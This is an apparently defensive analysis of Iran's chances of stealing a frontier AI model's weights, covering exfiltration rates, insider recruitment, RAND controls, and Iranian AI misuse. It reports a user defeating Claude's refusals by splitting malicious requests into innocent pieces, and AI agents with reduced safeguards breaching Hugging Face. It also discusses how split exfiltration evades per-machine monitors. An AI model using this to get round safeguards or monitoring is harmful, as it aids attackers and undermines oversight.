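Mabna's total may not be the highest. The Justice Department's 2020 indictment, *United States of America v. Hooman Heidarian and Mehdi Farhadi*, accuses two men of hacking universities, defence contractors and foreign policy organisations from Iran since at least 2010. The alleged hacking lasted longer than the Mabna campaign and had more sensitive victims. But it also involved many intrusions around the world, so even if the total were larger, it would be unclear, as with Mabna, how much data came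 from any one of them.

### Claims of very large thefts

On 20 March 2026, three weeks into the war, a group calling itself APT Iran claimed on Telegram to have stolen technical documents on the F-35 fighter, information about interceptor missiles, contracts and internal email from Lockheed Martin, the American company that makes the aircraft. Researchers at the security firms Flashpoint and Check Point put the claimed amount at 375 terabytes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cyber Daily's *F-35 hacked?* (2026) gives it as 375 gigabytes, a thousand times less.

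At the HBO rate of 18 GB a day, copying 375 GB would take three weeks, which is well within what Iranian hackers seem able to do. Copying 375 TB would take 57 years. Even a connection of one gigabit per second, used continuously for nothing else, would need about five weeks, and a defence contractor would miss that only if it barely monitored its network.

Nobody could check the claim against the files, because APT Iran had not published any when Cyber Daily reported it. Someone selling F-35 blueprints would normally show buyers a few pages. Lockheed Martin first said only that it was aware of the reports, and a day later said there was "no evidence indicating these reports are accurate". APT Iran at first demanded more than $400 million not to sell the data to America's enemies. Hackread's *Dark Web Market Lists Alleged 375TB Lockheed Martin Data for $600M* (2026) describes how a criminal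 marketplace called Threat Market then advertised the data on 26 March. Cybersecurity Dive reports an asking price of more than $598 million.

Cybersecurity Dive calls APT Iran a hacktivist collective, and its connection to the Iranian state is unclear. A later claim weakens its credibility. Tech Times UK's *Iran Hackers Claim They Crippled AT&T in Texas* (2026) reports that the group claimed in September 2026 to have caused a telephone and internet outage in Texas, which the operator, AT&T, blamed on people trying to steal cable.

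Handala's claims are different because there is usually a real intrusion behind them. The group did wipe computers at Stryker, but SentinelOne notes that the company has never confirmed Handala's figures for wiped devices or stolen data, including the 50 TB. Stryker later published a letter from Unit 42 and summarised it as finding no evidence that the hackers got into the systems of customers, suppliers or partners. That summary doesn't address whether the hackers copied Stryker's own files.

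Handala later claimed to have permanently wiped 12 petabytes (12,000 TB) at Stryker, Cyber Daily reports. That is exactly 60 GB for each of the 200,000 systems it claimed to have hit. Such a round number suggests that someone multiplied a guess at the average data per computer by the number of computers. If the 50 TB figure was produced in a similar way, it is an estimate of the data on the network rather than the amount copied out.

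The California water theft followed the same pattern. Handala said it could have cut off the water supply but chose not to. SentinelOne judged from the published material that the hackers had reached customers' billing records and a system that improves the accuracy of field crews' GPS equipment. Cal Water's preliminary findings showed no disruption to water or billing. That same month, Handala claimed to have hacked an Israeli radar, but its evidence showed the administration page of a telephone system, according to Hackread's *Handala Claims Israeli Radar Hack, But Evidence Shows Phone Admin Panel* (2026).

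It is sensible to believe that Handala got in somewhere but to discount heavily what it says it reached or took. APT Iran has not shown that even its claims of a break-in can be trusted. If either group claims to have stolen a model, a developer or journalist could ask for a small portion of the weights, which the developer could compare with the original.

### Volumes and rates

The table gives the average daily copying rate, where the public record has enough data to calculate it, and how long a 2 TB file would take to copy at that rate.

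| Theft | Amount | Who vouches for the amount | Average per day | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mabna, all 322 universities, 2013–17 | 31.5 TB | US prosecutors | 17 GB | 116 days |
| Mabna, average university | 98 GB | Calculated from the total | 0.05 to 0.1 GB | 50 to 100 years |
| HBO, 2017 | 1.5 TB | The hackers | 18 to 29 GB | 70 to 110 days |
| Albanian government, one email theft | 3 to 20 GB | CISA | Not public | – |
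| California Water Service, 2026 | 5 GB | Handala published it | Not public | – |
| Jail supplier, 2026 | 130 GB | Reuters received it | Not public | – |
| Stryker, 2026 | 50 TB | Handala only; the company found no sign of it | Not public | – |
| Lockheed Martin, 2026 | 375 TB or 375 GB | APT Iran only; the company found no evidence | Not public | – |

The larger the reported theft from a single victim, the weaker the evidence for its size. Above the 130 GB that Reuters received, the evidence is the word of people who were demanding money or trying to frighten the public. The larger thefts may still have happened, since companies have good reasons not to publish how much they lost, and a victim that kept poor logs may not know.

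### Taking 2 TB from one watched network

An Iranian team that copied data out of an AI developer as fast as Mabna did from all its victims combined would need 116 days to take a 2 TB file. With a fixed 1% chance of detection each day, as in the earlier worked example, the team would have about a 31% chance of finishing undetected. If the risk grows with the amount of data leaving, the chance falls to about 13%. Both figures leave out the time the team would need to find the file.

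The comparison overstates the team's ability, because no one at Mabna ever had to hide 17 GB a day from a single set of defenders. HBO is the only case here in which Iranian hackers may have done that, and its defenders were probably looking for other things, or may not have been looking at all.

A team might try to recover Mabna's advantage by splitting the file. Developers run a popular model on many servers, and an intruder who controlled a hundred of them could take 20 GB from each. A monitor that checks each machine separately would miss this, but a cap on all data leaving the data centre would still work, because the pieces add up to 2 TB. The intruder would also have to control a hundred guarded servers, and there is no public record of Iranian hackers controlling one.

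The size of the file shouldn't lower an estimate of Iran's chances twice, though. Receiving and storing a few terabytes is easy, as Mabna's servers showed, and the HBO hack suggests that Iranian hackers can keep up a useful pace for weeks. Transfer is hard mostly because someone might notice. A reader who has already given an Iranian team a one in ten chance of staying hidden for the whole theft has therefore allowed for most of the difficulty of moving the file.

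An egress limit slows down even a thief nobody has noticed. At 5 GB a day, copying 2 TB would take 400 days. No public case shows an Iranian group staying that long inside a company that watches its network closely, let alone sending out data every day.

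## Employees and recruits inside the target

An employee who decides to steal a model's weights is already inside the company's network and may already have much of the access needed to reach them. The employee logs in with a genuine hardware key, on a company-managed device, from an approved location, so the controls that make a stolen password nearly useless don't stop the theft. The theft is also easier to hide because security staff expect to see the account in use every day. The employee still has to move a very large file out. Using an insider is better for Iran than hacking if Iran is more likely to recruit such a person than to reach the weights from outside.

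### How a state acquires an insider

Five of the 38 attack routes that RAND listed in 2024 work through people. A state can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, or train a candidate and get them hired. It can also gain leverage over the company, for example as an investor, or persuade company leaders to grant access, sometimes in secret. US sanctions make these last two routes hard for Iran, which would need a convincing front company.

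The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible the human routes are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Recruiters can hide whom they work for and, as RAND points out, fit their story to the employee. Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might be approached by a supposed transparency campaigner. This matters for Iran because few people at an American AI company would knowingly help it. APT42's hackers, who pose as journalists and event organisers, already have much of the skill required. Recruiters can also extort an employee by asking for a harmless-looking favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threatening to report the employee for it.

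RAND's scale may understate the danger of an insider with a state behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the same five grades of attacker. The third grade groups insiders with criminal teams of about ten professionals and a budget of up to $1 million. The fourth covers attackers with about a hundred people, a year and $10 million. An employee working for a state would combine an insider's access with something like the fourth grade's resources, and defences built to level 3 are not meant to stop such an attacker.

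### The Google chip case

On 18 February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three engineers who lived together in San Jose. *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) names Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor, who had both worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at an unnamed company that makes Snapdragon phone chips. All three came from Iran, and Samaneh had become a US citizen. There are 14 counts: one of conspiracy, twelve of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and one of obstruction.

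Prosecutors say Samaneh sent more than 300 Google files to a messaging service based outside the United States between August 2021 and July 2023. Soroor allegedly sent more than 35 during an internship of about three months in 2022. The files, which went to channels bearing the three defendants' names, described the security and cryptography of Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones, and included training material on its machine learning accelerator. Prosecutors do not list an AI model among the categories of Google secrets.

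Google's monitoring software logs the files that employees send out. In June 2022 the company found that Soroor had copied internal files to a USB drive, and she signed a statement saying she had deleted everything. Google detected Samaneh's uploads in July 2023, almost two years after they began, then cut off her access and fired her.

The couple allegedly switched to photographing hundreds of computer screens by hand over several months, which left no file transfer to log. On the night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. While they were in Iran, the photographs were opened on one of her devices, and Khosravi opened other secrets from his employer. The announcement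 does not describe a handover to anyone in Iran.

The indictment also does not allege that the Iranian government directed the theft. None of the 14 counts is for economic espionage, the separate American offence of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors say that Google's secrets ended up on work devices belonging to two other employers, which would fit engineers trying to advance their careers. The indictment mentions that Khosravi had been a lieutenant in Iran's army, but military service is compulsory for Iranian men, so this is weak evidence of state involvement.

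One of the three defendants has pleaded not guilty and all are free on bond, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. The charges, which have not been proven, carry up to ten years in prison for each theft count and up to twenty for the obstruction count.

### Two cases with a closer link to Iran's military

In 2019 prosecutors accused Amin Hasanzadeh, an engineer in Michigan, of taking technical information about a supercomputer for the aerospace industry. Michigan Public's *Iranian-born engineer accused of sensitive document theft to face detention hearing* (2019) reports that he allegedly began six days after he was hired and sent the material to a brother in Iran whom the government linked to military programmes. The timing might mean that he took the job in order to steal, but it could equally mean that a relative asked him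 for information he had access to.

The other case led to a conviction, though for exporting parts rather than copying data. In July 2026 a jury found Mahdi Sadeghi guilty of conspiring to send electronic components to Iran in breach of US sanctions, as ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026) reports. He had worked for the American chipmaker Analog Devices, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Judge Grants Bail to Iranian Engineer*. Prosecutors say his co-defendant, Mohammad Abedini, founded a company that has the IRGC as a client and made a navigation system for Iran's Shahed drones. The Times of Israel's *Iran-born engineer wins bail ahead of US tech export trial* reports the defence's reply that there is no evidence that anything Sadeghi exported ended up in any drone.

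Abedini never stood trial in the United States. Italy arrested him but released him after Iran detained an Italian journalist, whom Iran also released.

### Whom Iran has recruited or pressured

The best-known American recruit is Monica Witt, a former counterintelligence agent in the US Air Force who moved to Iran in 2013. US prosecutors charged her in 2019 with revealing a secret defence programme and helping Iran compile files on former colleagues it could target. They also charged four Iranian hackers with using fake online accounts to try to get malicious software onto those colleagues' computers. One of the four was Behzad Mesri, who is also accused of the HBO theft.

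Iran has recruited far more people in Israel, where the authorities have arrested dozens of citizens since 2024. Handlers often made contact on the messaging service Telegram and paid for small jobs such as spraying graffiti. Some then asked for photographs of military bases, and a few asked recruits to kill someone. This kind of recruitment is cheap and works on people who need money, which most employees of a leading AI company do not.

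Iran also pressures people abroad through their families. It has questioned and detained relatives of BBC Persian journalists to make the journalists quit, and the BBC complained to the United Nations about this in 2017. Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, wrote from an Iranian prison that he was arrested in 2016 after refusing to spy in Europe for Iranian intelligence. Iran convicted him of spying for Israel.

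So Iran is able and willing to threaten an engineer whose parents live in Tehran. No publicly known case involves an engineer at an AI developer. These recruits supplied names, photographs and observations, and none is known to have been asked for a large file from a company's servers.

### Documents compared with a weights file

At 10 MB each, a high estimate for technical documents, the roughly 335 Google files would total about 3.4 GB. A 2 TB model is about 600 times larger. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent an average of only three files a week, and Google still eventually noticed.

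An insider could not practically steal model weights by photographing a screen. A screen full of characters can show perhaps 2.5 kilobytes, so copying 2 TB would take about 800 million photographs.

An insider can take know-how much more easily than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Experts at their workshop consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the biggest threat to these insights. An employee can pass on some of them in a short conversation. They can be very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief who has only the know-how must still pay to train a model, an expense that stolen weights would avoid.

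In the Chinese case at Google, former engineer Linwei Ding took documents about the computing systems the company uses for AI, and a court convicted him of trade secret theft. The case suggests that an Iranian recruit who copied something from an AI developer would be more likely to take documents than weights.

### Controls that apply to employees

RAND's recommendations start to address insiders directly at level 3. Even authorised staff should work with the weights only through narrow interfaces that prevent copying, or on an isolated network that no storage device can enter or leave. RAND suggests limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who have direct access on the isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Making a full copy should require approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

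At a company with 5,000 employees, a recruiter who won over one at random would have a 2% chance of getting someone on a list of 100 people.

The output limits matter as much as the lists. RAND's examples are a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. It also warns developers to assume that a thief needs to take at most a tenth of a model's file size, because a thief can store the weights less precisely and may not need all of them. The table applies both limits to a 2 TB model and to a tenth of it.

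| Limit | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Server releasing 400 KB an hour | 570 years | 57 years |
| One researcher with 1 GB a month | 167 years | 17 years |
| Fifty researchers' accounts, 1 GB a month each | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |

A lone insider could not steal the model under either limit. The last row is more worrying, because an intruder who took over many researchers' accounts could use all their quotas. Fifty full quotas would total 600 GB, or 30% of a 2 TB model, whereas RAND itself suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the weights a year. A developer that gives out individual quotas therefore needs an overall cap as well.

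Logging is less effective by itself. RAND asks for an uneditable record of every sensitive action, plus regular searches for stray copies of the weights. Google's logs helped it catch Samaneh Ghandali, but only after nearly two years of alleged uploads. Stopping a thief who can take 2 TB in twenty days requires someone to read the logs the same week, or an automatic block.

Requiring a second person's approval, as Anthropic does for access to its weights, forces a thief to recruit two people or deceive one. The rule is weakest against deception, because a loyal colleague may approve a plausible request without checking it. RAND adds that the rule offers little protection if staff can bypass it, for example through an emergency override.

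It is uncertain how far developers have put these controls in place. In 2024 RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, give users full access to the weights. Anthropic's security standard still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. An ordinary researcher may therefore have more access than RAND's limits would allow.

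Iran might do better to use a recruit to help its hackers, as it allegedly used Witt. Someone with no access to the weights could still tell the hackers who approves requests and which systems hold the file, or give them an approved device. This would help them get in and find the file, the stages where outside hackers lose time and risk exposure. The output limits and the second approval would still apply.

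### Why origin is a poor guide

All the cases of technology taken from American companies concern individuals, and courts have not always accepted the government's account. Prosecutors indicted the Iranian scientist Sirous Asgari in 2016 over research at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. A judge dismissed the charges in November 2019 for insufficient evidence, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Asgari stayed in custody until the United States deported him in June 2020.

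Proving a theft also doesn't prove that a state was behind it. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld Ding's theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage for China, as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. The evidence of state direction is weaker still in the Google chip case, because prosecutors have not charged it.

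War makes such mistakes more likely. Sadeghi's lawyer urged jurors not to let the conflict with Iran affect their view of him, according to Law360's *Engineer Plotted To Send US Tech To Iran, Jury Is Told*. The judge had barred evidence about a deadly drone attack in Jordan to avoid "unfair prejudice".

Screening people by origin would also do little to protect the weights. Suppose a developer employs 200 people with family in Iran, and one in 5,000 such people would steal for Tehran. Excluding all 200 would remove a 4% chance that one of them is a thief, but it would do nothing about the other employees. Witt, for example, was born in Texas. A recruiter using a false identity can approach anyone, and would probably avoid the people the company was watching.

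Suspicion of employees with family in Iran may help recruiters. An engineer whose relatives there are threatened is the person best placed to warn the company, but will do so only if they don't expect to lose their job for it. RAND's security level 3 includes a programme for staff to report security risks, which could be one of a developer's cheapest defences against this kind of pressure.

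## Whether Iran would commit its best operators

Hackers who can stay hidden for months inside a well-defended company are scarce in any spy service, and Iran has plenty of other work for them. RAND's fourth grade of attacker, which a developer at level 3 is not equipped to stop, has about a hundred people and a year to spend on one operation. The APT35 unit whose files leaked in 2025 had about 60 members for all its work. A theft therefore depends on whether Iran would tie up its best people as well as on how good they are:

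chance of a theft in a year = chance that Iran assigns a capable team × chance that the team succeeds

If there is a one in twenty chance that Iran commits its best operators in a given year, and a one in a hundred chance that they then succeed, the chance of a theft that year is one in 2,000. The one in a hundred combines a rough one in ten chance of staying hidden with another one in ten for getting in, reaching the weights and everything else. The one in twenty is a guess, and its accuracy depends on what the war has done to Iran's hackers and what Iran's leaders want from them.

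### The war's effect on the hackers

The American and Israeli strikes that opened the war on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the US and Iran signed a memorandum in June aimed at ending the war, but talks had stalled by early December. The two sides still exchange strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. The US says it is blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz. Days of talks with Qatari mediators in early November ended with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with no breakthrough* (2026). Iran wants any interim deal to include an end to the war in Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's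 demands*.

Early in the war, CSIS thought the fighting had probably weakened Iran's hacking. Israel had reportedly bombed the country's cyber warfare headquarters, and air strikes or counter-hacking may have destroyed equipment. Internet traffic fell to about 1% of normal, though it was unclear who had caused the shutdown. CSIS expected hackers to fall back on less secure connections that are easier to trace, and to struggle to keep their existing access around the world while gaining new access. But Iran's decentralised command would soften the loss of leaders, because hackers can make more decisions for themselves.

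SentinelOne reports that the shutdown lasted 88 days and that connections only partly returned. The group Infy had gone silent during the January shutdown, so such cuts can stop some teams, though the state probably exempts others. A program copying a model's weights to a rented server abroad could keep running through a shutdown, but a team in Iran without an exempt connection could not respond if the developer noticed something.

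The war also gave the hackers urgent new work. Besides retaliating against companies such as Stryker, they have gathered intelligence for the fighting, and CSIS noted that they used security cameras to support military strikes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who had Claude compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region, including a list of American personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that US officials are also investigating suspected Iranian links to cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial ships.

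### Too few hackers, or access in reserve

SentinelOne, writing about three months after CSIS, put more weight on the access Iran keeps in reserve. It judged that Iran's most valuable asset in cyberspace is having options, since hackers who gain access for spying can hand it to another team. On this view, Iran's hackers are less exhausted than they appear.

Events since then suggest that Iran's hacking recovered. CSIS had said that activity would probably pick up if Iran restored some of its equipment and connections. The October attacks on refrigeration controllers in France hit more than 700 shops, causing fires and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Sabin reports that Paul Nakasone, who used to run the US National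 Security Agency, told Axios that Iran's hackers are now operating at "a different level".

The recent activity of UNC1549, the group with the strongest record against defence companies, is a better indication of whether Iran has people free for a patient theft than the refrigeration attacks, which used controllers exposed to the internet. SentinelOne cites Unit 42's discovery of six new versions of the group's remote-access tools between February and April, apparently aimed at the US, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. SentinelOne thinks the conflict sped up the group's existing spying. The team best suited to stealing a model therefore seems to have survived the first months of the war, but it was busy with that spying.

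The time required is another reason to doubt that Iran would commit its best operators. If finding the file took 90 days and copying it at the speed of the HBO theft took another 70 to 110, the team would be occupied for 160 to 200 days, not counting the time spent breaking in. By then the developer would probably have released a better model. A commander who needs to know where American ships are this week would have trouble justifying the use of the team for that long.

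SentinelOne's view matters most if Iran already has a useful foothold. Hackers who broke into a software supplier for some other reason might find that an AI developer is one of its customers. They would already have done the slowest part of getting in, and a small team could try to get further. The shortage of people that CSIS describes would then be much less of an obstacle.

### What Iran would want from a frontier model

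Propaganda is the weakest reason to steal a model's weights. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) judges that AI has helped Iran most clearly in information warfare. One group whose customers include the Iranian government makes anti-American Lego-style cartoons, and says AI lets it produce two minutes of video in about a day. A group that can already do this gains little from stealing a model whose main strengths are reasoning and code.

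Iranian institutions also use commercial models for planning. Anthropic found three accounts tied to state propaganda bodies that used Claude to write manuals, build fake personas and adapt official bulletins for foreign readers. Claude is not available in Iran, so the users hid their location with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly mentioned where they worked.

Weapons research is a stronger motive, but there is less evidence that Iran is pursuing it with AI. Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for weapons software or military procurement, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, controls much of that area, but Anthropic does not connect the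 group that used Claude to Tehran. Recorded Future says nobody has independently confirmed that Iran uses AI on the battlefield.

Iran's best reason to want the weights is to get a model's hacking and coding ability without its safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits safeguards that greatly reduce what Mythos will do for attackers. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the user then got further by breaking the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A stolen model would spare Iranian hackers most of this trouble, though so would a free open-weight model.

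Revenge could be another motive. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments and to identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) says the military kept using it after a government ban. Having the weights might let Iran study how its enemy's tool makes mistakes. But if Tehran wanted to punish Anthropic, wiping office computers or publishing staff emails would be quicker, and its hackers have used both tactics many times.

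No publicly known Iranian statement, leaked file or American indictment names model weights as a target. Recorded Future reports that in 2021 Khamenei ordered a national AI strategy to build up domestic research and reduce reliance on foreign technology. That shows a general interest in AI, but it does not show that Iran ordered anyone to steal a particular model.

AI companies have caught groups from other countries trying something closer to weight theft. Anthropic traced campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through distillation to seven Chinese labs. A Google report describes a Chinese group, UNC6508, stealing AI research from North American universities, medical centres and defence institutions, according to Kahan (2026), a journalist at the Israeli news site Ynet. These companies were also watching Iranian users, and caught them doing other things. This is only modest evidence that Iran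 has not made weights a priority, because a company is more likely to notice misuse of its product than quiet probing of its network.

If Iran wanted weights for its own use, its motive for hacking seems strong enough to make an attempt possible. But a year of an elite team's time is a lot to give up during a war, particularly when hackers can get much of the benefit by paying for an account. A fair guess is a one-in-twenty chance per year of a deliberate, well-staffed attempt while the fighting goes on, and even that may be too high.

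### How Iranian hackers use AI

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (late 2025) said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. Recorded Future reached much the same conclusion about Iran in July 2026, saying that AI had sped up the research, phishing and malware writing that Iranian groups were already doing. The table lists some of the documented cases.

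| Who | AI used | What for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT42 | Google's Gemini and others | Inventing a persona to suit a target's biography; building attack infrastructure | Recorded Future; Kahan |
| MuddyWater | Gemini and an unidentified model | File-transfer code; probably parts of a backdoor | Recorded Future |
| CyberAv3ngers | ChatGPT, until a ban in 2024 | Researching industrial equipment and writing hacking scripts | Sabin |
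| Ababil of Minab, a persona probably tied to the MOIS | ChatGPT | Refining a script that deleted a vehicle-tracking company's databases | Recorded Future |
| Unnamed Iran-linked user | Claude | Profiling hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora; disguising malware | Anthropic |
| Unnamed Iranian user with 16 free accounts | Claude | Phishing pages, a program that spies on Windows computers, tools for stealing mailboxes | Anthropic |
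| Two units linked to Iran's security agencies | Claude | Surveillance software, including a browser extension that collects people's identities | Anthropic |

Most of this is preparation. Anthropic says the user with 16 accounts had Claude design and test tools but did not use it to run live operations. Iran was also still spending much of its technical effort on its own citizens while fighting a war abroad. That user targeted people inside Iran, as did the two security units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year.

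Hackers who use AI can still do poor work. According to Recorded Future, the French security firm HarfangLab examined a campaign against human rights activists in January 2026 and found that AI "could not compensate" for hasty work and a shallow understanding of the technology. MuddyWater left emojis in its backdoor's error messages, which led researchers to suspect that a model had written part of the code. Newer models probably write better malware than either group had in January, so these cases are weak evidence that Iranian hacking would be as clumsy now.

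The evidence that Iranian hackers run open-weight models is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is supercharging Iran’s cyber threat, Dream CEO Shalev Hulio warns* reports Hulio's claim that cheap Chinese AI is helping Iran mount more sophisticated attacks. His company sells cyber defence, so it benefits from fear of such attacks. The claim is plausible because open-weight models are free to download and their makers can't ban anyone from using them, but the developers' reports don't document a case of Iranian hackers doing so.

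The most important recent change is that CyberAv3ngers, which Recorded Future calls GreenJuliett, seems to be building AI into its own systems instead of asking a chatbot for help. OpenAI banned the group's ChatGPT accounts in October 2024. Sabin reports that two years later, Recorded Future found signs that the hackers had set up LiteLLM, a program that gives users access to many AI models through one interface. Recorded Future also saw traffic between servers probably linked to the group and servers hosting Claude. It has not established that AI played any part in the refrigeration attacks.

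### Agents that carry out the break-in

An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions by itself, such as scanning a network, trying a password and deciding what to do next. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state group using its model this way. A year later, Anthropic said the method had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. IntelFusions reports that the number of servers running ARTEX, a free agent that carries out break-ins largely unaided, doubled in a month to 2,978.

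Two of Anthropic's cases show what small groups can now do. A single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations, including political parties and media companies, and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, several times more than the largest independently verified Iranian theft from a single victim. Anthropic does not say whether the provider limited its outgoing traffic. Attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and devices without updates.

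In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The system then gained higher privileges and moved through internal systems, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI later said its own models had carried out the intrusion during a security test for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

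This is strong evidence that software can now handle entry and part of reach with little human help, even at a technology company, but weaker evidence about a theft of weights. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, so the agents were fast but detectable. They also ran on OpenAI's best models with the safeguards turned down, which Iran's hackers do not have.

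Anthropic's report also contains a closer test. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen AI keys from one vendor attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The criminal wanted to use the model rather than copy it, and Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, but this is the only case in these reports of an attacker using AI agents to try to reach a frontier developer's restricted model.

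### Whether AI closes Iran's gap

AI should help Iran most with finding unknown software flaws (zero-days), an area where Iran trails Russia and China. Anthropic reports that a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them university students, used Claude to search network device software and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google has identified the first zero-day attack program that it believes an attacker built with AI. Either method could work for an Iranian team, although neither company reports an Iranian group doing this.

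AI also helps hackers stay hidden. Russian state hackers had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware, then rebuild it until the products missed it. Defences that look for known malware protect poorly against this. AI doesn't affect an egress limit, which counts the data leaving a network whatever program sends it, and a second employee still has to approve access to the weights. So AI helps much more with breaking in than with transferring the weights, because the file stays the same size.

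Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they combine AI models and tools into a working operation, rather than in technical skill. By that measure, most of the Iranian cases are still less dangerous, since the users mainly asked for tools and text, but CyberAv3ngers' new system suggests that some of them are catching up. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that Iranian-aligned groups had become less vocal about their operations in recent months while they adopted new tools.

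The larger effect may be on Iran's willingness to try. If an ordinary team with good AI agents had the same one in a hundred chance of success as an elite team, Iran would not need to spare its best people, and the chance that it makes an attempt in a given year might be as high as one in four. That would raise the yearly chance of a theft fivefold, from one in 2,000 to one in 400, without any team becoming better than Iran's elite team is today. HarfangLab's finding and the failed attempts on Claude suggest that ordinary teams cannot yet match elite ones, so the true chance is probably closer to one in 2,000.

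Defenders use AI too. Google's agent Big Sleep helps its defenders, and the company thinks the early discovery of the AI-built zero-day may have prevented a mass attack. Unlike most victims, a frontier developer has its own unreleased models, which are usually better than anything an intruder can rent. It can also monitor how people use its product. An Iranian team that asked Claude for help breaking into Anthropic would reveal its plan to the company, though the team could avoid this by using an open-weight model.

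Other companies are less well placed. The software developer Simon Willison argues that the Hugging Face break-in is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to powerful models is making software harder to secure. A small supplier may have to defend itself with a weaker or more restricted model than the one attacking it. UNC1549 has already reached defence contractors through suppliers like this, and outsiders got a key to Anthropic's models through one in April. AI probably helps Iran more in attacking these suppliers than in reaching the weights themselves.

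## What Iran could do with a stolen model

Once Iran had the weights on a server it controls, it would need to know the model's architecture and have compatible software to run it. It would also need electricity, a few engineers, and enough accelerator chips, the processors that do a model's calculations. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

### Making the file work

RAND thinks a thief may be able to work out a model's architecture from its weights, but getting the model to run efficiently can still take a lot of work. For example, most layers of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, use a new form of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) that takes less computation. vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models, had to change the core of its program to support this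 design efficiently, and Moonshot contributed some of the code.

A thief would get no such help. But the hardest change involved prefix caching, which saves a model from reprocessing text it has already read. Without it, a model still gives the right answers, but more slowly. The slowdown would be worst for hacking agents, which send the model a long history of commands and results at every step. Thieves who also copied the developer's software for running the model would avoid the problem, and that code is tiny compared with the weights.

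Iranian engineers have practice with smaller models. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025) describes an Iranian company, Part AI, that has published Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and helped build a public ranking of 25 open models. Recorded Future could not tell whether Iranian chatbot companies train their own models or run other people's, but running other people's models is the skill needed to use a stolen one. In a 2021 Iranian study, 44% of graduates planned to emigrate. Emigration would hurt a large service more than a single copy of a model, which a handful of engineers could maintain.

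### Two or three servers

Stanford's *Introducing SH4_G8TF64.1, now with 8x H200 GPUs* describes a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory. The minimum for a 2 TB model is then:

2,000 GB ÷ 141 GB = 14.2, so 15 chips

Two such servers have 16 chips and 2,256 GB of memory, which leaves 256 GB for running the model, mainly the data it stores about each conversation.

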